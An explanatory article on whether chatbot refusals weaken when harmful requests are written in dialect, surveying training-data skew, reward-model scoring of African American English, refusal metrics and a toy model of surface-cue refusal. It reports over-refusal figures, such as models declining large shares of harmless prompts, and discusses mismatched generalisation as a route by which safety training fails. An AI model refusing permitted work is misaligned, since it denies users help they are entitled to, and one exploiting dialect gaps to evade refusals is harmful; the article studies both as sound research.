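# How safety training inherits the norms of its data, and whether dialect weakens a model's refusals

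## What does it mean for safety training to inherit the norms of its data?

Developers train chatbots to decline some requests, such as a request for help with a violent crime, and to answer the rest. The training stages that teach this are called safety alignment, and they use requests paired with the desired answers, along with human judgements about which of two answers is better. Much of this material is in Standard American English or the standard form of a few other large languages. Researchers have begun to ask whether a model learns the writing habits in these examples as well as a sense of what is harmful. If it does, its refusal of a harmful request might be weaker when the request is in a dialect than when the same request is in the standard form.

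The wording of a request can change while its meaning stays the same. For *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) hired speakers of African American English (many studies call it AAVE or AAL) to rewrite test questions in their own dialect, including a harmless math question about a school trip. The Standard American English version opens with "John is raising money for a school trip" and includes "How much money is John missing". The African American English version opens with "John been raisin' money fo' a school trip" and includes "How much money John be missin'". In both versions, the trip costs $300, the school pays half and John has $50, so the answer is $100.

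The rewriters could change grammar and add fillers, but they had to keep the numbers, units, names and intention of each question. Other speakers of the dialect then checked that each version sounded natural, and people who do not speak it checked that no essential information was missing. This produced 1,216 pairs of questions. Across the models that Lin and colleagues tested in late 2024, average accuracy fell from 59.7% in Standard American English to 52.9% in African American English. The questions were sums, logic puzzles and coding tasks, which no model should refuse, so the result is not evidence about safety, but it does show that a change of form can alter a model's behaviour when the task is the same.

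### How a model comes to refuse

In pretraining, a language model processes an enormous quantity of text, mostly from the web, and learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). After this stage it can continue almost any text, including harmful text, and has no policy about what to decline. The developer adds that policy in what *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) calls the post-training stage.

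Post-training usually starts with instruction data, which consists of example requests paired with answers for the model to imitate. Training adjusts the model's parameters θ to make each token of the answer as probable as possible, given the request and the tokens before it. Formally, for a request x and an answer y, it maximises the sum of log P<sub>θ</sub>(y<sub>t</sub> | x, y<sub><t</sub>) over the tokens of the answer. This formula does not refer to harm, and *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) points out that the same objective can teach a model to draft a tutorial or a phishing email. The model learns to refuse because some of the examples pair a harmful request with a refusal, which is how *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes safety alignment. According to *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), the refusal is often a stock phrase made up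 of an apology and a statement that the model cannot help.

The next kind of data is preference data, which consists of pairs of answers to the same request, with a judgement of which is better. *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise* (2025) distinguishes preference data, where the request is safe and both answers comply, from data that pairs a refusal with a compliant answer. Developers can mix the two. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026), Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna used 10,000 pairs that rank a refusal above a harmful answer and 10,000 pairs for harmless requests, some of which rank a helpful answer above a refusal.

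People cannot judge every answer a model might produce, so developers often train a reward model on the preference data to do the judging. It takes a request x and an answer a and returns a score r(x, a). In the usual set-up, the probability that a person prefers answer a to answer b is σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A wider gap in score means a surer preference. Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that score well, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. If the reward model has learned to give lower scores to a certain way of writing, those scores also affect what the chatbot learns. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, trains the chatbot on the preference pairs without a reward model.

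Many services add a guard model, a separate classifier that labels prompts or answers as safe or unsafe while the chatbot is in use. The guard has its own training data and gaps. Zbib and colleagues tried Llama Guard 3 on Arabic, which it does not officially support. Users of a commercial chatbot usually cannot tell whether a refusal came from the chatbot or the guard, so some researchers prefer to test models they can run themselves, without a guard.

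### Dialects, standard varieties and diglossia

A dialect is a variety of a language that belongs to a region or community, with its own grammar, vocabulary and often spelling. The standard variety is the one that schools teach and that publishers and officials use. Linguists do not regard dialects as faulty versions of the standard. In December 1996, the school board of Oakland, California, decided to recognise the variety that many of its African American students spoke, and a public row followed. The Linguistic Society of America (1997) responded in its *Resolution on the Oakland "Ebonics" Issue* that the variety is "systematic and rule-governed like all natural speech varieties". The Conference on College Composition and Communication, an association of American writing teachers, takes the same view.

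The school-trip sum contains one such rule. In "He done ask the school", the word "done" before the verb marks the action as complete. Singlish, or colloquial Singapore English, has other rules. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) reports from the linguistic literature that speakers regularly leave out the subject pronoun and add particles such as "lah", which softens an utterance. A prompt in either dialect is neither a typing error nor a disguise. It is also more than a list of features: when Lin and colleagues inserted features of African American English into standard prompts by rule, scores generally fell by much less than with the human rewrites. That is a reason for caution about any study that makes its dialect prompts artificially.

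Some communities use two varieties of a language for different purposes. Ferguson's *Diglossia* (1959) introduced the English word for this arrangement and described it in Arabic, Modern Greek, Swiss German and Haitian Creole. People use the "high" variety for sermons, news broadcasts, political speeches and university lectures, and the "low" one with family and friends. Children learn the low variety at home and the high one mostly at school, through grammatical rules and "norms to be imitated". In Ferguson's original formulation, no section of the community uses the high variety for ordinary conversation. Hardly anyone grows up speaking Modern Standard Arabic at home, whereas millions of Americans grow up with something close to Standard American English.

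Parts of Ferguson's account are out of date (Greece made its low variety the official language in 1976), but two of his observations matter for training a model on text. The high variety had a large and respected written literature, and the low varieties had no settled spelling. Written text therefore leans towards the high variety, and when a low variety does appear, the same word can be spelled several ways. Arabic speakers online also use Arabizi, Arabic written in Latin letters.

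### Norms of form and norms of conduct

"Norm" has two senses here. Norms of form determine what counts as well written, including grammar, spelling, tone, and how a question should be phrased, while norms of conduct determine what counts as harmful, and to whom. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* makes a similar distinction between the "syntactic and procedural expectations" of an instruction and the "normative status" of the request.

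A developer that trains its model to refuse help with fraud is deliberately teaching it a norm of conduct. If every fraudulent request in the training examples is neatly written in Standard American English, the developer may also unintentionally teach it a norm of linguistic form. Preference data makes the two especially hard to separate because a judge's choice between two answers combines judgments about harm, clarity and perhaps how educated each answer sounds.

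Norms of conduct can be uneven too. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), a large audit of model behaviour, found that models from several developers protected some demographic groups less than others. The paper suggests that safety data concentrates on the most publicly prominent kinds of abuse and has too few examples of others, such as abuse of disabled people, though it could not confirm this from the models' behaviour alone. Norms of form also affect how models judge people. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) found that language models make prejudiced judgements about speakers of African American English from the dialect alone, so the form of a person's writing can affect what a model concludes about their conduct.

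### The claim in three links

Haq and Saldías claim that safety alignment relies on surface cues, such as standard phrasing, and that the safeguards fail when those cues are missing. A surface cue is a feature of a request's wording or spelling, not what the user is asking for. The full argument has three steps.

1. The data favour some norms of form and conduct over others.
2. Training ties refusal partly to those norms, so that the model reacts to surface cues as well as to the harm in a request.
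3. Requests that diverge from the norms therefore meet weaker refusal.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. A developer may have collected more varied data than its critics suppose. Even a model trained on narrow safety data might refuse based on a request's meaning, because its pretraining data included many varieties of the language and it could recognise a dangerous request in any of them. *Mood Matters* (2026) gives some reason to doubt this. It found that refusal depended partly on familiar sentence types, and that more varied safety data weakened this dependence. That result concerns sentence types, though, and may not apply to dialects.

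A model that relies on surface cues may still refuse harmful requests written in dialect. African American English shares most of its vocabulary with Standard American English, so if the cue is the name of a weapon, it will still be there after the rewrite. The dialect itself might also trigger refusals. Xue and colleagues argue that models learn harmless cues along with harmful ones and then refuse harmless requests that contain them. A model that had learned to associate a dialect with harmful requests would refuse its speakers more often.

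Weaker refusal in a dialect could result from the norms of the safety data, but it could also occur because the model understands the dialect poorly, whatever norms the data contained. To show that the norms are the cause, a study has to inspect the data, change the training or examine the model's internals.

### Measuring refusal

Studies of refusal use three rates. The harmful-prompt refusal rate is the share of harmful prompts that a model declines. Over-refusal means declining a harmless request, and its measure is the refusal rate on benign prompts. The unsafe-response rate is the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful answer; many papers call it the attack success rate. Here are invented figures for 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts:

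| Model | Harmful prompts: refused | Harmful prompts: harmful answer | Harmful prompts: other answer | Harmless prompts: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Answers everything | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Selective model, standard variety | 90 | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Same selective model, dialect | 60 | 5 | 35 | 10 |

The refusal rate on harmful prompts is not enough to judge a model, because a model that refused everything would score perfectly and be useless. As a diagnostic, Zbib and colleagues trained five Arabic-capable models on refusals only. Refusal of harmful prompts reached its ceiling within a few steps, but refusal of harmless prompts also passed 80%, by step 10 in three of the models and by step 30 in the other two. The same problem appeared before any such training. Fanar, an Arabic-centred model, refused 74.7% of harmful prompts and Qwen2.5-7B refused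 69.9%, which makes Fanar look safer, but Fanar also refused 28.8% of harmless prompts, compared with 8.3% for Qwen.

The selective model in the table illustrates a mistake that matters more for dialects, which is to assume that fewer refusals mean more harmful answers. The model's refusals of harmful prompts drop from 90 to 60 when the prompts are in dialect, yet harmful answers do not increase, because nearly all the extra answers are muddled or harmless. If H is the harmful-prompt refusal rate and q is the share of the remaining answers that are harmful, the unsafe-response rate is (1 − H) × q, and a change of dialect can raise 1 − H while lowering q. Zbib and colleagues give some idea of how large q can be. Of 44 replies to harmful prompts that human annotators did not accept as effective refusals, 25 were harmful, 9 mixed a refusal with harmful content, 6 were confused or irrelevant,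 and 4 steered the user towards something safe. q is therefore 57%, or 77% if the mixed replies count as harmful.

Harmless prompts also need testing in both varieties. If a dialect lowers refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts alike, it makes the model more compliant in general. If it lowers refusal rates for harmful prompts but raises them for harmless ones, it makes the model worse at telling the two apart, which requires a different fix.

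Results also depend on what researchers count as a refusal. Haq and Saldías counted 1,743 refusals from one model, but only 38 were explicit refusals on policy grounds. The rest were evasions, such as asking the user for the full prompt. Their prompts covered sensitive topics but were not malicious, so they measured something closer to over-refusal than to the refusal of harmful requests. Automatic labelling also introduces errors. The classifier that Zbib and colleagues used to detect refusals matched human labels in 88.7% of cases overall but only 77.5% for Arabizi, a difference large enough to create or hide a gap in refusal rates between varieties.

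## Whose language and whose judgements of harm are in the training data?

The argument starts with a claim about training data, and outsiders can check that claim for models whose developers publish their training text. Pretraining text also matters, because it affects how well a model understands each variety of a language before safety alignment begins.

### African American English in pretraining text

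Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, searched 12 open collections of mostly English pretraining text for African American English. They used a classifier that estimates which demographic group's language a text most resembles. An earlier research team had trained it on tweets, matching each tweet's location to census figures on the neighbourhood's racial make-up. Deas and colleagues counted a document if African American English was its most likely label. The dialect's share of documents ranged from 0.007% in RedPajama to 0.18% in RedPajama-v2. It was lower still in FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational text included as a baseline, where they counted 15,907 documents out of 1.8 billion, or 0.0009%.

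The classifier makes many mistakes, so these figures are rough. Three native speakers of the dialect with backgrounds in linguistics read texts that it had flagged in C4, a widely used collection of web pages. They found features of African American English in 44.7% of the texts that the classifier rated 50% to 60% likely to be in the dialect, but in only 23.0% of those rated above 90%. Many of the others were lists of search terms or musicians' names. C4 probably contains fewer documents in the dialect than reported, although the classifier could also miss dialect inside a mostly standard document.

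In the filtered version of C4, annotators judged that 51% of the texts with real dialect features were unlikely to come from a native speaker. Most of those did not look like human writing, and others were corporate social media posts or forum comments, often with exaggerated features. About 12% of the flagged documents shared runs of eight tokens with hip hop lyrics. A model learns little from lyrics and marketing copy about how a speaker of African American English would ask it for advice.

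Some people write to chatbots in dialect. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) ran automatic recognisers over 162,842 opening messages from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and found features of African American English in 0.50% of them and Singlish particles or words in 0.04%. The first figure is higher than any share that Deas and colleagues found in pretraining text, but the two studies used different detectors, so the size of the difference means little. The WildChat sample left out messages labelled as toxic, and toxicity labels tend to flag dialect too often, so the real share of messages in dialect may be higher.

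### What the filters remove

Developers filter web text before training on it, and some of this filtering removes a disproportionate share of text in dialect. C4 exists in two versions, with and without a block list of offensive words. The classifier flagged 447,032 of 395 million documents as African American English in the version without the list, and 280,604 of 365 million in the version with it. The block list therefore removed about 37% of the flagged documents, compared with about 8% of all documents. Before filtering, the most frequent feature of the dialect was a missing form of "to be", as in "he running", but it was far less prominent afterward.

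More recent filters use a trained model to score each text for its language, toxicity or quality. Deas and colleagues ran 16 of these filters on equal samples of African American English and standard English from RedPajama-v2, and 13 gave the African American English texts lower average scores, which makes removal more likely. But the African American English sample consisted of texts that the classifier had rated at least 80% likely to be in the dialect, and at that level most of the flagged texts in C4 contained no dialect features. Some of the filters may therefore have been giving lower scores to lists of names.

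A second test avoided this problem by using texts from known sources: transcribed conversations, tweets and hip hop lyrics. Eleven of the 16 filters were more likely to keep the conversations than the tweets or lyrics, so genre as well as dialect affects what they keep. Since transcripts of everyday conversation are scarce online, Deas and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources may affect how much of the dialect is in the training data more than the filters do.

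### Instruction data and safety data

Instruction and preference data are closer to the point where a model learns to refuse. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) audited 21 public post-training datasets, counting words that have an American form and a matching form from elsewhere. American forms were in the majority in every dataset, and across all of them they made up 76.17% of nearly 29 million matches. Their share was highest in the safety-preference data:

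| Kind of post-training data | Share of American forms |
|---|---|
| Task mixtures | 71.77% |
| Instruction tuning | 75.95% |
| Human feedback | 83.08% |
| Chat | 84.35% |
| Reward-model feedback | 84.72% |
| Safety preferences | 86.86% |

This is good evidence that safety data leans towards one national standard. It is weaker evidence about dialects, because a dataset full of British spellings could contain just as little Singlish.

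Reviews of safety data usually count languages, not varieties within them, so they don't show whose English a dataset contains. *SafetyPrompts* (2024), a review of open datasets for testing and improving the safety of language models, found that English dominated and suggested this partly reflects who publishes the datasets. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) gives the count as 113 of 144 datasets (78.5%) in English only. Some of these datasets are for testing models, so the figure is not a share of training data.

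*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that English also dominates the research literature on benchmarks, alignment methods and attacks, even though the paper excluded English-only studies. This may be partly because researchers who test a less common language usually test English alongside it for comparison.

Developers do not always know what is in their own data. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, ran language identification on the instruction data for Tülu 2, an open model that its developers meant to train on English. They found that about 13.1% of the examples were in other languages. Most of these came from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. UltraChat, the instruction data for another open model, was 99.9% English. Language identification gives African American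 English and Standard American English the same label, so this kind of audit would not reveal a lack of dialect.

The Tülu data also suggests that instruction training can help a model with language varieties that are rare in the data. After training on that mix, the model's reading comprehension improved in all nine languages that Ryan and colleagues tested, although most had only a small share of the examples. But in Bengali, which had 71 of about 1.3 million examples, its score fell by 8.2% on a second task, which required it to find an answer in a passage. Neither task tested whether the model refuses harmful requests.

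### Who judges the answers

Preference data reflects the judgements of the people who compared the answers. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, reported that its annotators were mostly English speakers from the United States and Southeast Asia. Ryan and colleagues noted in 2024 that most later preference datasets with human judges did not describe their annotators. One exception is PRISM, which documents its participants' backgrounds in detail.

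Many open models are trained on preference judgements made by another language model. Ryan and colleagues traced the training of four chat models from 2023 and found that three (Tülu 2, Starling and Zephyr) used preference judgements from GPT-4. Asking for GPT-4's dialect or nationality makes little sense. Its judgements of harm come from its own training, which OpenAI has not published, so even when an open model's preference data is fully public, the source of the norms behind it can be unknown.

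The fourth model, Llama 2 Chat, had human judges, but Meta kept both its instruction data and its preference data private. Deas and colleagues could not examine the pretraining text of GPT-4o or Llama 3 because it was not available. Outsiders can measure these models' refusals but cannot trace a difference to the data, because they do not know which language varieties the safety examples use, how many judges spoke a dialect, or whether the judges were told how to treat one. It is reasonable to suspect that closed models have the same skew as open ones, since both depend heavily on web text, but nobody outside the companies can confirm it.

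### How reward models score dialect

A reward model's scores reflect the preferences in its training data, so researchers can test whether dialect affects those scores without knowing who made the judgements. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) ran this test on 17 reward models, using African American English. They started with RewardBench, a standard test that pairs each prompt with a better and a worse answer, and removed items containing computer code, which left 1,843.

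Two sets of rules converted the prompt and both answers into the dialect. The first set has ten grammar rules, such as leaving out "is". Three speakers of the dialect had checked these rules on a large sample of sentences and found each one acceptable at least 91.4% of the time. The second set respells words to reflect pronunciation. Linguistics students who spoke the dialect had rated its output 4.69 out of 5 for preserving the meaning, but only 3.01 for sounding natural.

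A reward model is correct on an item if it gives the better answer the higher score. The 17 models were correct on about 78% of the standard texts on average, and on about 74% of the dialect texts. Every model did worse in dialect, by between 1 and 7 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. The average drop of about four points amounts to roughly 70 extra mistakes on 1,843 items.

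RewardBench includes questions about safety, but Mire and colleagues gave one accuracy figure per model across all prompt types. They also listed eight example items that a reward model got right in standard English and wrong in dialect. In dialect, the model preferred a harmful answer over a refusal in three of them and a refusal over a helpful answer in another three, including a harmless question about turning off the lights in a room. The examples are only illustrations, but training on scores with this weakness could teach a chatbot to refuse too little in some cases and too much in others.

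Both answers in the test were in dialect, whereas a chatbot usually replies in standard English even when the user does not write in it. A dialect prompt with two answers in standard English would be closer to ordinary chatbot training, and reward models might lose less accuracy on it.

Mire and colleagues then tested whether a text scored higher in one variety than in the other. On the RewardBench texts, all 17 models scored standard English higher, by between 0.44 and 1.03 standard deviations. They repeated the comparison on 2,365 pairs in which people had written both versions, mostly tweets with standard English equivalents. This time six models scored standard English higher, nine scored African American English higher and two showed no significant difference. Mire and colleagues favour the explanation that tweets without a prompt are unlike anything a reward model normally scores. Another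 possible explanation is that the conversion rules produced odd text, with spellings such as "divusity" for "diversity", and that this oddness partly accounted for the lower scores. That would also weaken the accuracy result, which rests entirely on the converted texts.

The clearest finding is that when the prompt was in African American English, every reward model scored a reply in standard English above the same reply in dialect, by between 0.34 and 0.85 standard deviations. Training on such scores rewards a chatbot for answering in standard English whatever the user writes. Some users may want that. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English rated a chatbot that used their dialect as less trustworthy than one that used standard English. Rewarding standard English affects how a reply sounds but does not directly affect whether the model refuses.

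Mire and colleagues suggest that the loss of accuracy comes partly from a lack of dialect in the preference data. They found public training data for 13 of the 17 reward models and scored it with the same classifier that Deas and colleagues used. Each model's data had an average score for African American English between 0.05 and 0.08, compared with 0.39 for the human-written dialect texts and 0.19 for their standard equivalents. Some of the datasets were about safety, but each average covers all of one model's training data, so there is no separate score for the safety examples. Dialect seems to be scarce in preference data, but these scores do not establish that the scarcity caused the loss of accuracy.

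A later study gives reason to doubt that reward models simply mark dialect down. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) used the pairs that Lin and colleagues had paid speakers to write, such as the school-trip sum, so awkward machine conversion was not a problem. For each pair it took the difference

Δr = r(standard version) − r(dialect version),

which should average zero if a reward model responds only to meaning. For eight of ten reward models the average differed significantly from zero, so most of them did react to the form of the text. The direction was not constant, though. Every model favoured standard English on some kinds of task and African American English on others. Two reward models from the Allen Institute for AI also leaned in opposite directions. The one built on a base version of Llama 8B had an average difference of +0.41, in favour of standard English, and the one built on the instruction-tuned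 version had −0.19.

The study also scored individual tokens, and those that appeared only in the dialect versions got higher scores than those that appeared only in the standard ones. This counts against the idea that reward models penalise dialect words as such. Together with the mixed results on tweets, it suggests that reward models score African American English inconsistently rather than uniformly low. Inconsistent scores could still make it harder for a model to distinguish harmful from harmless requests in dialect, but they would not make refusals predictably more or less common.

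### Whose values

Norms of conduct are harder to find in a dataset than spelling, so researchers usually look for them in the trained model's behaviour. Ryan and colleagues used 245 questions from international surveys on subjects such as politics, religion and technology, with representative answers from seven countries. They measured how closely each model's answers matched each country's, before and after alignment. Before alignment, Llama 2 was 2.5 percentage points closer to Nigerian opinion than to American opinion. The chat version was 3.5 points closer to American opinion. Alignment also widened the gap between American and Jordanian opinion from 0.3 to 4.5 points in America's favour, and the gap between American and Chinese opinion from 1.4 to 3.1, but hardly changed the comparison with Germany and Australia. The other models showed similar trends.

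These models date from 2023, so the result is best treated as historical. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026), a survey of research on the variety of model outputs, collects other studies in which models lean towards the values of the United States and Protestant Europe. It attributes this partly to skewed training data and unequal internet access. Studies of finished models cannot separate the effect of preference data from that of pretraining. Agreeing with American opinion on religion is also quite different from judging which requests to refuse. *Safety Is Not Universal* (Brito, Rios and colleagues, 2026) examined something closer to refusal, and found that a model's protection against requests for hateful text could vary by up to 42% depending on which group the text targeted.

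### Does the skew carry over into behaviour?

Ryan and colleagues also measured how alignment changed models' understanding of different varieties of English. They used transcripts of American, Indian and Nigerian speakers playing a game in which one player gives hints and the other guesses a secret word. The model read each conversation up to the correct guess and had to supply the word. Before alignment, accuracy was only about 5% to 8% in every variety, with gaps of about one point between them. Instruction training raised one Mistral model's accuracy by 29.3 points for American speakers, 20.3 for Nigerian speakers and 15.2 for Indian speakers. The largest gap after alignment was 17.1 points, and preference training added little to it.

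Alignment helped all three groups, but it helped Americans most. That fits the idea that skewed instruction data produces skewed behaviour, but Ryan and colleagues compared finished models without changing the data, so they could not test which part of it was responsible. The game also measures understanding, not refusal, and a model that understands some groups better than others might still refuse them all at the same rate.

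A study of Starling's reward model gives reason not to assume that a bias in one stage always reaches the next. The researchers gave the reward model 554 questions from Reddit that ask for an opinion about countries, such as which has the best flag, and tried 181 countries as the answer. On average, it ranked 99.4% of the other countries below the United States. Across the countries in Gallup polls of American adults, its ranking correlated with the poll results at 0.926 for 2017 and 0.849 for 2023.

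The Starling chatbot was trained on that reward model's scores but did not reproduce its ranking. Its preferences stayed close to those of its base model. Ryan and colleagues suggest that questions like these did not come up during preference training, so the reward model's bias did not affect the chatbot's answers to them.

The same may be true of dialect. If preference data contains hardly any prompts in African American English, a reward model will rarely score answers to them, so any bias it has against the dialect will have little effect on the chatbot. The chatbot's behaviour in the dialect will then depend on how much of what it learned from standard English prompts carries over.

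## Why would a refusal learned in one variety fail in another?

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, in *Jailbroken* (2023), hypothesised that safety training can fail to generalise to a domain in which the model already has capabilities, which they called mismatched generalisation. They were writing about GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, which are now old models, but the idea applies to any model that learns to understand text in one stage and to refuse in another.

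Pretraining covers far more language than safety training. Even a tiny share of a web-sized pretraining collection can be thousands of documents in a dialect, whereas a much smaller safety dataset could easily contain none. A model can therefore learn to understand a dialect in pretraining and then see no refusals in it during safety training. Wei and colleagues doubted that making models larger would solve this on its own, and argued that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

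Knowledge of standard English helps a model understand dialect, and refusal might transfer in the same way. Whether it does depends on which features of the training examples the model associates with refusing.

### A toy model of refusal

Suppose that refusal depends on two properties of a request. One is its harmful content, h, which runs from 0 to 1. The other is s, which also runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the wording resembles that of the harmful requests in the training data. Each has a weight, and the probability of refusal is

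P(refuse) = σ(w<sub>h</sub>·h + w<sub>s</sub>·s − 4),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>), the same function as in the reward-model formula. The −4 makes refusal unlikely by default. When h and s are both 0, the model refuses 1.8% of the time.

Now suppose that h and s always agree in training, so that every harmful example has h = 1 and s = 1, and every harmless one has h = 0 and s = 0. The model's behaviour on these examples depends only on the sum of the two weights. If the sum is 8, the model refuses 98.2% of the harmful ones however the 8 is divided. A developer who tested it on more requests of the same kind could not tell one split from another. The differences appear only when a harmful request (h = 1) has unfamiliar wording:

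| Weights on harm and wording | s = 1 (standard) | s = 0.7 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.3 (dialect) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 0 | 98.2% | 98.2% | 98.2% | 98.2% |
| 4 and 4 | 98.2% | 94.3% | 88.1% | 76.9% |
| 2 and 6 | 98.2% | 90.0% | 73.1% | 45.0% |

The change of wording lowers the quantity inside σ by w<sub>s</sub> × (1 − s). The refusal rate falls slowly at first and then faster. With the even split, moving s from 1 to 0.7 lowers the rate by about 4 percentage points, and moving it from 0.7 to 0.3 lowers it by another 17. A study that finds no gap in a mild dialect is therefore weak evidence that a more distant one has no gap.

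The surface cue s has to be something that harmful examples share and harmless ones lack, such as typical openings, sentence patterns or key words. A model cannot tell from standard grammar alone whether to refuse, because the harmless requests in instruction data are mostly in standard English too.

Machine-learning researchers call this situation underspecification. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues treat it as a general problem for the field in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) describes how to detect it by training several models that perform alike on familiar data and checking whether they behave differently on unfamiliar data. The paper concludes that all but the simplest tasks and models are underspecified to some extent.

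### Which split does training choose?

Training ends with one particular split, even though the data allows many. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes each weight in small steps proportional to the model's error times that weight's input. In the toy model, h and s are equal in every example, so both weights always change by the same amount. If they start at zero, they stay equal and both end at 4.

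Among the weight pairs that sum to 8, the even split also has the smallest sum of squares, at 32, compared with 40 for weights of 2 and 6, and 64 for 8 and 0. This is consistent with a theorem about linear classifiers that can separate their training data perfectly. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves that gradient descent gradually approaches the solution with the widest margin between the classes, which here means equal weights. It also proves that the weights keep growing without limit, so the sum is 8 only because training happened to stop there. If training continued to a sum of 12 and the −4 stayed fixed, the even split would refuse 97.8% of the dialect requests. The percentages in the table are therefore only illustrative.

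The even split depends on both weights starting at zero and both inputs having the same strength. If pretraining had left w<sub>s</sub> at 4 and w<sub>h</sub> at 0, each would gain 2, and training would end with w<sub>s</sub> at 6 and w<sub>h</sub> at 2. Wording would also end up with three times the influence of harm if both weights started at zero but the model encoded wording about 1.7 times as strongly. The weight on wording would then grow 1.7 times as fast, and each unit of it would have 1.7 times the effect. If the model instead encoded harm more strongly, the split would be closer to 8 for harm and 0 for wording.

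Real models are also nonlinear and have many layers, and both properties affect which cue they use. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) used artificial datasets with two features, controlling how well each predicted the label and how easily a network could extract it. When both features were right 90% of the time, networks relied more on the easier one. If it was much easier, they could prefer it even when it was the worse predictor. Linear models showed little of this bias, but one hidden layer was enough to produce it, and further layers made it stronger. Unlike in the toy model, the two features in these datasets sometimes disagreed, which gave a linear model the information it needed to weigh them properly.

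Adding a little dialect to the training data might not solve the problem. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analysed linear networks trained on data in which one group of examples greatly outnumbers another. In a simple case, where the groups lie in unrelated directions and their centres have length 1, a group's influence on the trained network is π/(v + π), where π is the group's share of the data and v is the average spread within groups. With v = 0.1, a group with 45% of the data has an influence of 0.82 and a group with 5% has 0.33. The network can fit the rare examples almost perfectly in training and still do badly on new ones like them. If the spread is close to zero, the disadvantage nearly disappears. The theory covers linear networks and the further tests were on image classifiers, so the work shows how a shortage of dialect examples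 could matter but gives no figure for chatbots.

Xue and colleagues found evidence that a model's refusals can depend on something other than harm. They took harmful requests from safety training data and had GPT-4o remove only the harmful part. A version of Llama 3 without its original refusals declined 3.6% of the edited requests before safety training and 71.4% afterwards, even though the training also included harmless requests with helpful answers. They then had the edited requests rewritten in three steps, each further from the original. The refusal rate was 70.6% after a light paraphrase, 64.3% after the next step and 45.4% after the last, which left out several of the objects and events in the request.

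Refusal fell as requests moved further from the harmful examples, but the light paraphrase, the step most like a change of dialect, lowered the rate by less than one point. The model seems to have tied refusal more to the subject matter of those examples than to their exact phrasing. A request rewritten in dialect keeps its subject matter, so this result supports the general idea that refusal depends on surface cues but doesn't show that dialect removes them.

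### Unfamiliar spellings and tokens

Tokenisation is a more specific reason why dialect might matter. A tokeniser divides text into the tokens that a model processes, usually one for a common word and several for a rare spelling. "Missing" may be one token, while "missin'", from the school-trip sum, may be two or three. According to *Versteasch du mi?* (2026), a paper on language models and non-standard language, dialects need more tokens to express the same idea, and a high proportion of split words strongly predicts worse performance across languages. Even small differences in spelling produce different tokens. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) gives an example in which variants of one word involve 22 distinct tokens, and a model must learn to associate all of them with that word.

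If safety training ties refusal partly to particular tokens, refusal may fail when a dialect spelling produces different ones. It carries over only if the model treats both spellings as the same word, which the model has many chances to learn in pretraining but few in safety training.

But heavy splitting also makes a request harder to understand, and a model that misunderstands a harmful request is less able to help with it. Tokenisation could therefore weaken refusal selectively only if the model still understood enough of the request. It also affects some dialect features more than others. The "be" in "How much money John be missin'" is a familiar token in an unfamiliar place, and so are most of the words in a Singlish sentence that leaves out its subject, but Arabizi changes the script and therefore nearly every token. If tokenisation is the main cause, respelling a request should weaken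 refusal more than changing its grammar does.

The choice of tokeniser affects how well a model handles language variation. *TokSuite* (2025) compared 14 language models that differed only in their tokenisers, using a benchmark created by native speakers of five languages. An English-only tokeniser did better than larger multilingual ones on some kinds of variation, so coverage does not fully explain the results. Wegmann, Nguyen and Jurgens (2025), in *Tokenization is Sensitive to Language Variation*, found that the best tokeniser for tasks where spelling should not matter differed from the best one for tasks where it should, such as deciding whether two texts have the same author. Spelling should not matter for refusal, but these experiments did not measure refusal, and the link to safety is still mostly conjecture. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across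 Languages* (2026) warns in its ethics statement that unusual token splits may make harmful outputs more likely.

### The conditions for failure

A refusal fails in the way the argument describes only if the model understands the request well enough to give a harmful answer, the refusal depends partly on surface cues, and the dialect changes those cues. In the toy model, the loss w<sub>s</sub> × (1 − s) is zero if the refusal doesn't depend on wording or if the dialect keeps the wording that matters.

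Haq and Saldías propose a narrow version of the surface-cue account. They hypothesise that safety alignment works as a set of "lexical gates", in which explicit words, such as demographic labels, trigger refusal. If they are right, most grammatical differences would not matter, and a dialect would weaken refusal only where it used a different word in place of a trigger word.

Poor comprehension can look like the same failure. Suppose a model gives all its weight to harm (8 and 0) but detects only 60% of the harm in a dialect request, so that h is effectively 0.6. It will refuse 69.0% of such requests instead of 98.2%, although wording has no direct influence on its refusals. The remedy would be different, because this model would have to learn the dialect as well as how to refuse in it.

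### The case for transfer

Large models may represent what a request means separately from how the user wrote it. If safety training ties refusal to the meaning, the refusal should carry over to every variety the model understands.

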